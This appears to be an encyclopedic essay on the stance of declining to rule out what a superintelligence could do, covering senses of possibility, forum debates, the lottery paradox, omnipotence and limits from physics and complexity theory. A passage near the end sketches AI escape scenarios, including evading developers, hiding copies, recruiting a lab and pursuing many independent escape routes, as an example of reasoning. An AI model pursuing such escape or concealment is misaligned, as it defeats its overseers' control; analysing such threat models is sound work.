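# Declining to Rule Out What a Superintelligence Could Do

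## What the stance says and who holds it

Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on what a superintelligence could do. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though still subject to the laws of physics. Writers usually argue about its abilities one feat at a time. A feat is a specific thing it might be able to do, stated precisely enough to check. One much-debated feat is building a microscopic factory, out of diamond-like material, that uses air and sunlight to copy itself.

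A person asked whether a superintelligence could perform some feat can answer "it can", "it cannot" or "I do not know that it cannot". Some writers on AI give the third answer about every feat, unless physics or logic shows that it is impossible. They decline to rule the feat out, without claiming that a superintelligence could perform it or even that it probably could.

A superintelligence can perform a feat if even one method works, so saying it cannot means claiming that every method fails, including those nobody has thought of. A chemist who shows that one design for the factory would fail has ruled out only that design. Ruling out every design takes a broader argument, such as a physicist showing that any such factory would need more energy than sunlight supplies, or a logician finding a contradiction in the description of the feat. People who decline to rule things out think nobody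 is in a position to say "it cannot" without an argument that covers every method, because a smarter mind might find methods that humans have not.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far it must exceed human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguish it from superhuman AI in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), one of the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and figuring out what is true, even if top humans still win at a few tasks. They call it a superintelligence if neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any domain of practical importance. The research group AI Impacts sets a higher bar in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*,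 requiring arbitrarily high cognitive ability or arbitrarily large computing resources, limited only by physical law. The definition matters when applying a conclusion about one system to another. A limit on the strongest imaginable mind also applies to every weaker one, but that mind might be capable of feats far beyond the first systems to qualify as superintelligent.

### Four senses of "possible"

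Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from the word "possible". Suppose Anna is in a London station at noon and wants to be in Edinburgh, about 530 kilometres away.

- A thing is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, define this as consistency with the laws of logic. Anna cannot be both in Edinburgh and not in Edinburgh at five o'clock. As far as logic goes, though, she could arrive a thousandth of a second after noon.
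- A thing is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone knows how to do it. Anna cannot arrive in a thousandth of a second, because light itself needs nearly twice that. She could arrive at a quarter past twelve, given a suitable rocket.
- A thing is feasible if a given agent can achieve it with given time, resources and starting knowledge. Anna has a train ticket and no rocket, so a quarter past twelve is out. Five o'clock is feasible, if the trains are running.
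- A thing is possible for all we know if present evidence does not exclude it. Anna's brother has not heard whether the trains are running, and he says that she might make it by five. If a strike has closed the line, she can't, but his remark was still reasonable, because it described his evidence and not the railway. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility; the *Epistemic Modality* entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example "Given what we know about the weather, it might rain tomorrow".

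Someone who declines to rule out the diamond factory holds that, for all we know, a superintelligence could build it. Confusing different senses of possibility easily leads to two mistakes. One is to infer from "physics allows it" that a superintelligence could do it. Physics also allows a rocket to get Anna to Edinburgh by a quarter past twelve, but that doesn't mean she can get there by then. The other is to infer from "we cannot exclude it" that physics allows it, when it may only mean that nobody has done the calculation.

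Our physics could also be wrong. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible even for it?*, a page from the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, points out that extensive observations supported Newton's theory of gravity until physicists found regimes where it failed. A superintelligence that discovered another such gap might do things we currently believe to be impossible. Somebody who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would rule out only contradictions. In practice, people who decline to rule things out mostly accept well-tested physics as reason enough to say that a superintelligence could not do something.

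### Yudkowsky and Soares's statement

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solves protein folding. He and Soares later set out the general reasoning in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another of the book's online resources. Their example is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, who wrote *Nanomedicine*, designed on paper in 1998. It is a pressure vessel one micron across, made of diamond or corundum and holding gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to tissue as the same volume of natural red cells.

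Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that this exact design would fail. But they argue that someone can doubt the design without claiming that no substitute for the red blood cell could ever do hundreds of times better. Inventors before 1700 produced many aircraft that could not fly, even though working aircraft were possible.

They then generalise to feats that meet three conditions: the feat is a concrete task in the world, any method of achieving it counts, and we know that the laws of physics permit it. For such feats, they write, "history suggests that there is often some way to succeed", and they quote Arthur C. Clarke's law about elderly scientists who call things impossible. The third condition makes this appeal to history narrower than the stance itself, because declining to rule out a feat requires only that we do not know that physics forbids it.

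The statement has several hedges, including "often" rather than "always". Yudkowsky and Soares grant that sceptics have often been right that technologies would arrive later than the most optimistic people expected, but think the sceptics were wrong to say "never". They also grant that physical possibility is "no proof that engineers will be able to do it". Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out advanced molecular machinery. This guess rests on two further opinions, that the job is mostly thinking and that the testing need not take long. They see "no guarantee" that a superintelligence would choose this technology first.

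But Yudkowsky and Soares believe a lot more than "I do not know that it cannot". Near the end of the same page, they predict that a superintelligence "probably will have an utterly overwhelming technological advantage". That prediction needs separate support, because the absence of a disproof isn't evidence for it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, also from the book's resources, gives an example of support that would help. It is a lower bound, meaning an argument that an agent can achieve at least a certain amount. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, then at a billion operations per second it can do the work of a million spikes per second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. The figure of a thousand is open to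 dispute (they say there is no consensus on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "choosing" whether to fire), but this is at least an argument for "it can" on the narrow matter of speed.

Critics often complain that this stance amounts to science fiction. One objection listed in the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, and addressed in the book, is that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. People who decline to rule things out agree, but they doubt that physics rules out everything that seems absurd to us. The forum post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who looked at a photograph of nothing but blue sky and correctly guessed that it came from Indonesia. Many people would have called that impossible, though no law of physics prevented it. The example shows that gut feeling is a poor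 guide to impossibility, but it doesn't show that any particular feat is achievable.

### A strict form and a 50% default

People who decline to rule out what a superintelligence could do mean different things by it, as a 2023 argument on the forum LessWrong shows. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, prompted the argument. The post traces how research on building with diamond atom by atom stalled in the early 2010s, and concludes that such machinery would not be an effective plan for an AI hostile to humanity.

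The commenter Veedrac objected that the troubles of human researchers are little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Veedrac accepted that physical argument trivially rules out an AI that crashes the Moon into the Earth, and that it might rule out the tiny factories too, if someone showed that the necessary chemical bonds take more energy to form than anyone can store at that scale. Veedrac also thought a superintelligence might well fail at some important tasks that are solvable in principle, but wrote that "it seems implausible for me to know ahead of time which tasks those are".

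Veedrac claimed only that titotal's arguments did not show that a superintelligence would fail, and did not claim that it would succeed. In this strict form of the stance, a person says only that the feat is not ruled out, but can still have an opinion about it. Veedrac expected a superintelligence to manage the feat, but tried to keep that expectation out of the argument because it was not much use to anyone else.

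Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, went further in the same thread. He wrote that his intuition was that it is very hard to rule out physically possible things without very strong evidence, and that "by default things have a reasonable chance of being possible (e.g. 50%)" when someone applies sufficient intelligence to them. Unlike the strict form, which describes a gap in our evidence, a probability of 50% is an estimate of what a superintelligence would achieve, and it can be badly wrong.

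Greenblatt had earlier proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest human engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, think about molecular machinery for a billion years. They get 10<sup>30</sup> computer operations for simulations but can run effectively no interesting experiments. He gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success, and supposed that a superintelligence would be even more capable. He added that the same team, given every book that existed in 1900 and a huge amount of video of the world that year, would have a good chance of reinventing nearly all of modern technology on the first attempt.

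He offered little more support than that, and later in the exchange he said he was "just noting my stance". He also did not rely much on this stance, because he thinks the abilities of an extremely powerful superintelligence matter little if weaker AIs will already have made humanity obsolete by the time one exists.

A commenter who runs a molecular nanotechnology company had a good reply to the comparison with 1900. The commenter pointed out that we already know planes and rockets work, so a list of them is bound to make invention look easy, but nobody knows whether diamond factories would work. Physics may also permit things that we have no way to make from where we are now, such as certain superheavy atoms and microscopic black holes.

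The 50% also depends heavily on how the feat is worded. Suppose physics permits building the factory within a century, within a year, and within a week. The default then gives each version 50%. But anyone who succeeds within a week has also succeeded within a year and within a century, so the three probabilities can be equal only if the extra time adds no chance of success. Similarly, if a plan has five independent steps, each physically possible and given 50%, the whole plan has about a 3% chance of success. The default might work as a starting point for a broadly worded feat with no deadline, which is roughly how Greenblatt used it, but it would be a mistake to apply it to each step of a detailed story or to a feat with a tight schedule.

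The same commenter also objected to the billion years of thought. If someone holds some fingers behind their back, the 10,000 geniuses can think for as long as they like about how many there are and will still be guessing. This is correct, because no reasoning can extract an answer from evidence that would look the same whatever the answer was, and someone who holds the strict form can accept it. The two sides disagreed about whether the existing data on chemistry leave us guessing in the same way. The commenter thought that they do, at least for the reactions in question, and that only years of laboratory work would fill the gap. Veedrac found it hard to believe that everything humans have already measured leaves the answer so open.

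### Doubting a feat until someone shows a route

The opposite practice is to doubt a feat until someone shows how to do it, which is reasonable given how research usually goes. As titotal observes, most research topics that sound good in theory fail under real-world conditions, and a technology that is "not proven to be impossible" is not therefore "inevitable". At the current rate of research, titotal guesses, factories of this kind are at least 60 years away, if they ever come.

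In a separate discussion, titotal put the case more sharply. Suppose someone claims that a newly started AI, shut in a box, could kill everyone on Earth within a minute with a gamma-ray burst. A physicist proves that the plan can't work. The claimant replies that the AI is much smarter than either of them and would think of something else. Refuting a particular plan can't disprove a claim defended this way, so titotal wants anyone who believes there is a workable plan to produce one. This seems right against anyone who answers "it can", but it does not refute the strict form, since Veedrac never said that a workable plan exists.

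A milder version of the stance is to allow for unknown methods but expect few of them where humans have already searched thoroughly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the physics of energy production is so constrained and well understood that whatever a superintelligence builds will probably be something humans had at least considered. The argument is much weaker for a field that few people have explored, and according to titotal, only one experimental team worked on the diamond project.

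Someone who declines to rule out a feat still has to decide whether to consider it less likely when a proposed route to it fails. In the comments on titotal's post, 1a3orn imagined a woman who says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An expert shows the boilers are fine, and she answers that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may still be right, but 1a3orn thought her listeners should believe her at least somewhat less. Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied that his estimate would not measurably change, because the boilers had only ever been an illustration.

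An illustrative calculation suggests that both could be right. Suppose the feat has a 50% chance of being feasible and, if it is feasible, the named route has a 30% chance of working. If that route fails, the probability that the feat is feasible drops to about 41%. If ten routes fail in a row, each with a 30% chance despite the earlier failures, it drops below 3%. But if the named route had only a 1% chance, one failure barely changes the estimate, from 50% to 49.7%. For the microscopic factory, then, it matters how many other promising ways there are to build one, and nobody in the thread had a way to count them.

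## Why this is not a claim of omnipotence

Declining to rule things out doesn't imply that a superintelligence could do anything, though critics often read it that way. In a race with eight horses, a spectator who knows nothing about them can say of each one that it might win, but she knows that they can't all win. She can also say that all eight might finish, but this is no reason to think that they will.

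Someone can say of each feat on a list "I do not know that a superintelligence cannot do this" without claiming that it can do them all. Suppose the list includes making a lock that no possible pick can open and making a pick that can open every possible lock. A person who knows little about locks can't rule out either feat, but can be certain that at least one is beyond a superintelligence. If a list contains no such conflict, a superintelligence might, for all we know, be able to do everything on it, but this is still a weaker claim than saying that it can.

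For each feat, there is a scenario consistent with what we know in which a superintelligence can do it. It doesn't follow that there is a single scenario in which it can do them all. Drawing that conclusion is a mistake logicians call a quantifier shift, like going from "everyone has a mother" to "someone is everyone's mother".

### A hundred feats at 90% each

Suppose someone gives each of 100 feats a 90% chance of being achievable for a certain superintelligence, which is a much stronger claim than declining to rule the feat out. If the feats are independent, so that learning whether one is achievable doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance that all 100 are achievable is 0.9 to the power 100, or about one in 38,000. On average, ten of the feats will be out of reach. This person should think each feat is likely to be achievable, but be nearly certain that the superintelligence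 can't do them all.

The answer changes a lot if the feats are correlated. If they all depend on the same unknown fact, either all of them can be done or none can, and the chance of all 100 is 90%. In one of the table's two intermediate cases, there is a 5% chance that a single obstacle blocks every feat. Otherwise, each feat has an independent chance of about 94.7%, which keeps its overall chance at 90%.

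| How the feats are related | Chance that all 100 are achievable |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.003% |
| One shared obstacle accounts for half of each feat's risk | 0.4% |
| Ten independent groups of ten, each standing or falling together | 35% |
| All 100 stand or fall together | 90% |

Every row has an average of ten feats out of reach. If the feats are independent, several will nearly always be out of reach. If they are either all achievable or all out of reach, usually none will be out of reach, but occasionally all 100 will be. Feats can also conflict, like the lock and the pick, and then the chance of achieving them all is zero however likely each one is.

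Philosophers know this problem as the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, and a rule that allows people to believe anything with a probability of at least 99%. People may then believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one ticket will win. Together, these beliefs contradict each other. Kyburg concluded that believing each of several things does not always entitle someone to believe all of them together. He called insisting otherwise "conjunctivitis", according to *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012).

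Makinson had found a similar puzzle as a graduate student, in the preface to a mathematics textbook. Its author presumably believed every statement in the book, but admitted in the preface that errors must remain. This seems reasonable, even though the author's beliefs can't all be true. Some philosophers avoid both puzzles by refusing to believe anything uncertain, but Kyburg replied that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

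Makinson proposes to keep combining beliefs but to treat each combination as "lossy", with a loss that can be calculated. If someone is 90% confident in each feat, the chance that they are wrong about at least one grows by at most ten percentage points with each feat added. Two feats together are therefore at least 80% likely, and five at least 50%, but for ten the guaranteed minimum is zero. Without knowing how the feats are related, they can defend a claim about two or three of them together, but not about a long list.

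### What omnipotence would require

Even theologians rarely hold that an omnipotent being could do everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* recounts that Descartes thought God could have made it false that twice four is eight. Western philosophers and theologians, at least since Aquinas, have almost universally disagreed. They usually object that if God could make twice four equal nine, then it would be possible for twice four to equal nine, and it isn't. Most of them therefore limit omnipotence to what is logically possible.

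Even this limit leaves puzzles. A being can make a stone it can't lift, and a being can lift a stone it has just made, but no being can make a stone it can't lift and then immediately lift it.

The same article notes that a being who could perform only physically possible actions would not count as omnipotent. So even a superintelligence that could do everything physics permits would not be omnipotent in the theologians' sense, and people who decline to rule things out do not claim that it could do even that much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* adds that omnipotence requires opportunity as well as ability, so circumstances could never stop an omnipotent being from using its abilities. But they could easily stop a superintelligence, which couldn't build a microscopic factory without access to a laboratory, even if it knew exactly how.

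In Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, the denial is explicit: a superintelligence "is not omnipotent and can't obtain every describable outcome". It can't beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, for instance, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. It may not be able to count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly either. (Yudkowsky's Omni Test does imagine an AI with unlimited knowledge and power, but only to check whether a design would still be safe.)

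Yudkowsky makes a strong claim about how a superintelligence would compare with humans. He says we should not expect it to follow a plan when a human can think of one that would serve its goals better. We also should not expect a human to know that its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms is 10% too low, because the superintelligence would already have taken the human's reasons into account. This follows from his definition of a superintelligence as something no human can outdo in any cognitive domain. The definition also supports the claim that a superintelligence could do what humans already know how to do, given the same resources, but not that it could do something that would need a method nobody has found.

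### Kelly and Hoel on unlimited intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that fears of an AI takeover depend on assumptions without evidence. One is that intelligence can expand without limit. Kelly points out that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity known to science are finite, and infers that intelligence is finite too. He then asks why the limit couldn't be at our level, or only a little above it.

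Kelly also attacks what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. This is overstated, since physicists sometimes learn new things from old data, but he is right that many questions need experiments, and that experiments on living cells take time. He expects AI to speed up science without becoming "an instant god solving major problems in a flash", an outcome he considers highly unlikely but gives a probability above zero.

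Kelly is probably right that intelligence has a limit. Someone who declines to rule out a feat can agree with him, because we can know that a limit exists without knowing which feats lie beyond it. Yudkowsky compares this to a supernova, whose heat is finite but still far too great for an ordinary flame-retardant suit to protect against. When Kelly asks whether humans are already at the maximum, he is also declining to rule something out, and his question is not evidence that we are.

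The blogger Kaura gives some reasons to think humans aren't at the ceiling of intelligence in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Human heads have to fit through the birth canal, and our brains use a lot of energy for an animal our size. Our cortical neurons are nearly as small as they can get before random misfiring disrupts them. Evolution also selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing in groups, which takes different skills from engineering. A machine need not have these constraints. These are good reasons to expect the ceiling to be above us, but we can't tell from them how far above.

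Hoel had taken Kelly's side. He called the opposing view "deistic" and said it treats intelligence as a single dial with rocks at one end and a god-like AI at the other. He preferred to think of intelligence as adaptation to particular problems, and drew on David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that an algorithm that does better than another on one class of problems must do worse on some other class. Hoel thought a looser version of this principle holds for minds in general. He argued that no single mind could be best at everything, just as no organism could both hunt better than orcas and multiply faster than bacteria.

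The theorems are true but show less than this use of them suggests. They average over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern that any method could exploit. On that average, random guessing does as well as a human, yet humans easily beat it at most things they care about. Kaura makes a related point about tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive conditions that would kill any human. People can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, but tardigrades can't do the same to us.

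Kaura grants that no agent can solve every conceivable problem, but replies that "literally godlike competence is not needed" for an AI to be dangerous. The AI would only need to be far better than humans at a fairly short list of relevant things, and Kaura says no known law prevents this. That seems right. Kelly and Hoel have good arguments against a mind that can do everything, but these arguments don't show that a superintelligence would fail at any particular feat.

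### Whether feats come as a package

The disagreement about whether intelligence is a single dial does affect the calculation with 100 feats. If intelligence were one quantity, and each feat required a certain amount of it, a superintelligence that could do the hardest feat could do all the others, so the chance of doing all 100 would equal the chance of doing the hardest one. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate abilities, success at one feat is weaker evidence of success at the rest, and it is much more likely that some are out of reach.

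Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend the second picture. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that no finite entity could succeed at every goal in every environment, and that any single-number measure of this ability would be arbitrary, because someone has to choose how much each goal counts. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman results with errors that few humans would make. A foolish error therefore doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent result on one kind of task is no reason to assume the system is good at others.

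Kaura, however, observes that mental abilities in humans tend to go together. An AI might also switch between ways of thinking as the task requires, which would reduce the trade-offs Hoel had in mind. The truth is probably somewhere between these two views. Many feats would benefit from the same improvements in speed and memory, but a new drug and a new reactor also depend on different data, equipment and physical facts. The table suggests that even with moderate correlation, a superintelligence would be unlikely to be able to do everything on a long list. When a shared obstacle accounts for half the risk, the chance that it can do all 100 feats is only 0.4%.

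The same question came up in the comments on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, the forum post with the photograph of blue sky. The post has four other examples of people doing things that many of us would have called impossible:

- The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight.
- Magnus Carlsen played chess blindfolded against ten people.
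- The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.
- The drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, ran his business from prison.

Commenters objected to several of these examples. Guzmán's brother was running the business, and associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff, so money and connections may explain more than intelligence does. The robbers may have surrendered because it was in their interest.

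One commenter said that a single person with one such skill is close to business as usual, while having all of them at once would be "a completely different game". The commenter argued that anyone who denies AI could become extremely powerful must believe there is a specific human ability that AI can never achieve. Another commenter replied that the post gives no reason to expect all these abilities in one system, and asked for examples of people who have several of them.

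The commenter's dilemma relies on a quantifier shift. Someone can think there is probably an ability that AI will never achieve without being able to name it. The conclusion is more plausible than the argument for it, though, because each of these abilities exists in some human brain, so we know physics permits it. Software also accumulates skills more easily than people do, and language models already have expert or above-average knowledge of many fields at once. But we don't have this kind of evidence for feats that no human has performed, such as building the diamond factory.

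### When the charge is fair

In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), Michael Wulfsohn, who worked with AI Impacts, describes making this kind of mistake himself. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion within a few decades suddenly produces a superintelligent machine with abilities far beyond ours and complete power over humanity. He was surprised to find that he couldn't rule out any of the scenario's key components. Whenever he considered the probability of the whole scenario, he put it well below 50%, but it dominated his thinking anyway. He acknowledged alternatives such as slow progress or continued human control without taking them seriously.

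This is one person's account, and Wulfsohn says he has no basis for concluding that it has distorted other people's decisions in the same way. A commenter on the essay, who first learned about the subject from Yudkowsky's writing, reported a similar experience. The mistake seems easy to make, because a person can give sensible probabilities when asked and still spend nearly all their time planning for one outcome. Wulfsohn got out of the habit partly by working through other scenarios in concrete detail.

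An argument can fairly be accused of assuming omnipotence when it requires many feats and its author's only defense of each is that nobody can rule it out. For example, a story might have an AI escape from its developers' computers, hide its copies, persuade a laboratory to make proteins for it, and get a working self-copying machine from the first batch. Being unable to rule out any one of these steps does not make the whole story likely.

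An argument is much stronger if only one of many feats has to succeed. If an AI had 100 independent ways to escape, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 99.997%. But if all 100 relied on the same security flaw, the chance would be only 10%, so anyone making this argument needs to show that the ways are independent.

The charge is also fair when someone concludes that something will happen merely because it hasn't been ruled out. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming that greater intelligence and speed "translate directly into omnipotent control". That misdescribes their view. Yudkowsky expressly denies that a superintelligence would be omnipotent, and they predict an overwhelming technological advantage, which is much less than total control. But their prediction would deserve Reason's criticism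 if their only argument for it were that nobody can rule it out.

Reason also argues that nobody, however intelligent, can predict certain complex systems, including markets and ecosystems, both accurately and efficiently. If this is right, some feats of prediction are impossible by any method, and people who decline to rule out what a superintelligence could do would have to accept that.

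## What physics, logic and mathematics rule out

People who decline to rule things out make an exception for feats that would break a well-tested law of physics or contradict a proved theorem. Karl Popper observed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that laws of nature can be restated as prohibitions. Conservation of energy, for instance, becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine". Such a prohibition applies to every design, but it rests on assumptions and often allows a slightly different feat.

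### Energy, light and gold

Conservation of energy rules out an engine that gives out more energy than it takes in, cycle after cycle. Physicists derive the law from the assumption that the laws of nature stay the same over time, and no experiment has found an exception. Total energy is hard to define for the whole expanding universe, but that doesn't make such an engine possible. The law does not rule out unexpected sources of energy. Fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much energy as burning 2,700 tonnes of coal, which nobody in 1850 could have guessed from studying fires.

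Sending a signal faster than light is impossible if special relativity is correct and effects never come before their causes. In relativity, some moving observers would see a faster-than-light signal arrive before it was sent, and two such signals could carry a message into the sender's own past. Quantum entanglement correlates measurements on distant particles, but nobody can choose the results, so nobody can use them to send a message faster than light. A superintelligence on Earth therefore couldn't steer a rover around a rock on Mars in real time, because light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there. But software on the rover can steer it, as already happens on NASA's rovers.

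No chemical reaction can turn lead into gold. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around nuclei. They involve a few electronvolts of energy per atom, while removing protons takes millions. Even a superintelligence could not make gold from lead by chemistry, but a particle accelerator can do it. Scientists at CERN calculated that near misses between lead nuclei in the Large Hadron Collider produced about 86 billion gold nuclei from 2015 to 2018, or 29 trillionths of a gram. A chemist in 1890, before anyone had discovered radioactivity, might have said that no method could make gold from lead, wrongly extending a limit on chemical reactions to all methods.

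### Deutsch's stronger claim

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further than Popper. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he claims that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If physics permitted some transformation of matter that nobody could ever bring about, however much they knew, their failure would be a regularity in nature with no exceptions. Deutsch thinks only a law of nature could explain such a regularity. The laws would then forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that physics permits it.

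If he is right, someone with the necessary knowledge could eventually do anything that is physically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim, that there is "often" some way to succeed. A person can decline to rule out a feat without accepting either claim.

Deutsch's argument is weakest where it infers a law from permanent failure. Some feats may be out of reach only because of where we start. The universe is expanding so fast that nothing leaving Earth today will ever reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light-years away, although no law prevents a spaceship from being there. Deutsch could reply that the laws do forbid the journey from here, but if what the laws forbid depends on our circumstances, his claim becomes nearly true by definition and no longer helps us tell which feats are achievable.

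"Given the right knowledge" is also an important condition. Anyone can open a safe given the right combination, but that doesn't help a burglar who has no way to learn the combination. Arguments about what a superintelligence could do are usually about whether it could get the knowledge, and how long that would take.

### Programs that run forever

Some limits come from logic. A theorem that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a new program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "stops", the new program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be right.

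This applies to a superintelligence if no physical machine can compute anything that Turing's idealised computers cannot. That assumption is unproven, but no known machine violates it.

The theorem still allows a checker that gives correct answers for most programs and "I don't know" for the rest. It also allows people to settle particular cases by other means. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion five-state Turing machines (a simple type of idealized computer) eventually stop. Of those that stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. Larger machines can be much harder to settle. Logicians have described one with fewer than 800 states that never stops if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, but in that case nobody can prove this from those axioms. A superintelligence could prove it by adopting stronger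 axioms, but it would have to trust that those axioms are sound.

So a superintelligence couldn't promise to analyse every program anyone might give it. It could still write its own programs to be easy to analyse, as careful engineers already do.

### What NP-hard means

Other problems are solvable in principle but seem to take too long. Computer scientists measure how the number of steps needed grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Konstantin Kakaes describes two classes of problem in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A computer can solve problems in P in a number of steps that grows no faster than *n<sup>k</sup>*, for some constant *k*. It can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP that quickly, but may take longer to find one.

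The computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines Mark Zuckerberg asking an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, on his blog Computational Complexity, 2026). To verify a proposed group, a computer has to check 44,850 pairs of people, which takes almost no time. But three billion users form more than 10<sup>2,200</sup> groups of 300, and Fortnow says nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

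A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Mathematicians show this by finding a quick way to translate any NP problem into the hard one. The friends problem is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities.

An NP-hard problem isn't necessarily beyond a superintelligence, because NP-hardness concerns methods that are fast on every possible instance, including the hardest ones. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. Simplified models of protein folding are also NP-hard, yet real proteins fold. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026)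 that algorithms for NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP) are now much better, and that people rarely run into one they can't solve unless they go looking for it.

An approximate answer is also often good enough. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams so that as many pairs of friends as possible are on opposite teams. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but a method from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number of pairs. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that, as a result, even slightly improving on such guarantees is NP-hard for a whole range of problems. For the teams, this means that guaranteeing 88% for every possible class is NP-hard. But a class of 30 children has only about 540 million possible splits, so a laptop can try them all.

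### Whether P equals NP

All this hardness depends on P and NP being different. Most computer scientists believe they are, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it.

Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he thinks we have no good way to begin. One of his readers, Patrick, replied that someone a few centuries ago could have said the same about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved it by ruling out every denser arrangement. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, is more hopeful. He wrote in late November that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

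In October 2026, AI systems refuted three other widely believed conjectures about what computers can't do quickly. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about setting *n* variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the hypothesis, any method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Anthropic also found one, and *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that its model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

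The other two conjectures set speed limits for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and for finding the shortest paths between all points in a network. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had believed all three. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he published notes from two years earlier that gave his reasons, one of which was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. He had also believed the Unique Games Conjecture, so he scored himself one out of four.

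This is a good reason not to treat "nobody has found a method" as proof of a limit. But the new algorithms have almost no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. For the three-number problem, Anthropic reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. The conjectured limits were wrong, but predictions based on them about what a computer could do in practice would still have been nearly right.

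In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP, the algebraic version of P differing from NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table by adding up certain products of its entries. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that any method built from additions and multiplications needs more than a polynomial number of them to compute the permanent exactly. This limit also applies to a superintelligence if it uses only those operations. But if the table has no negative entries, a randomised method known since the early 2000s quickly gets within 1% of the answer.

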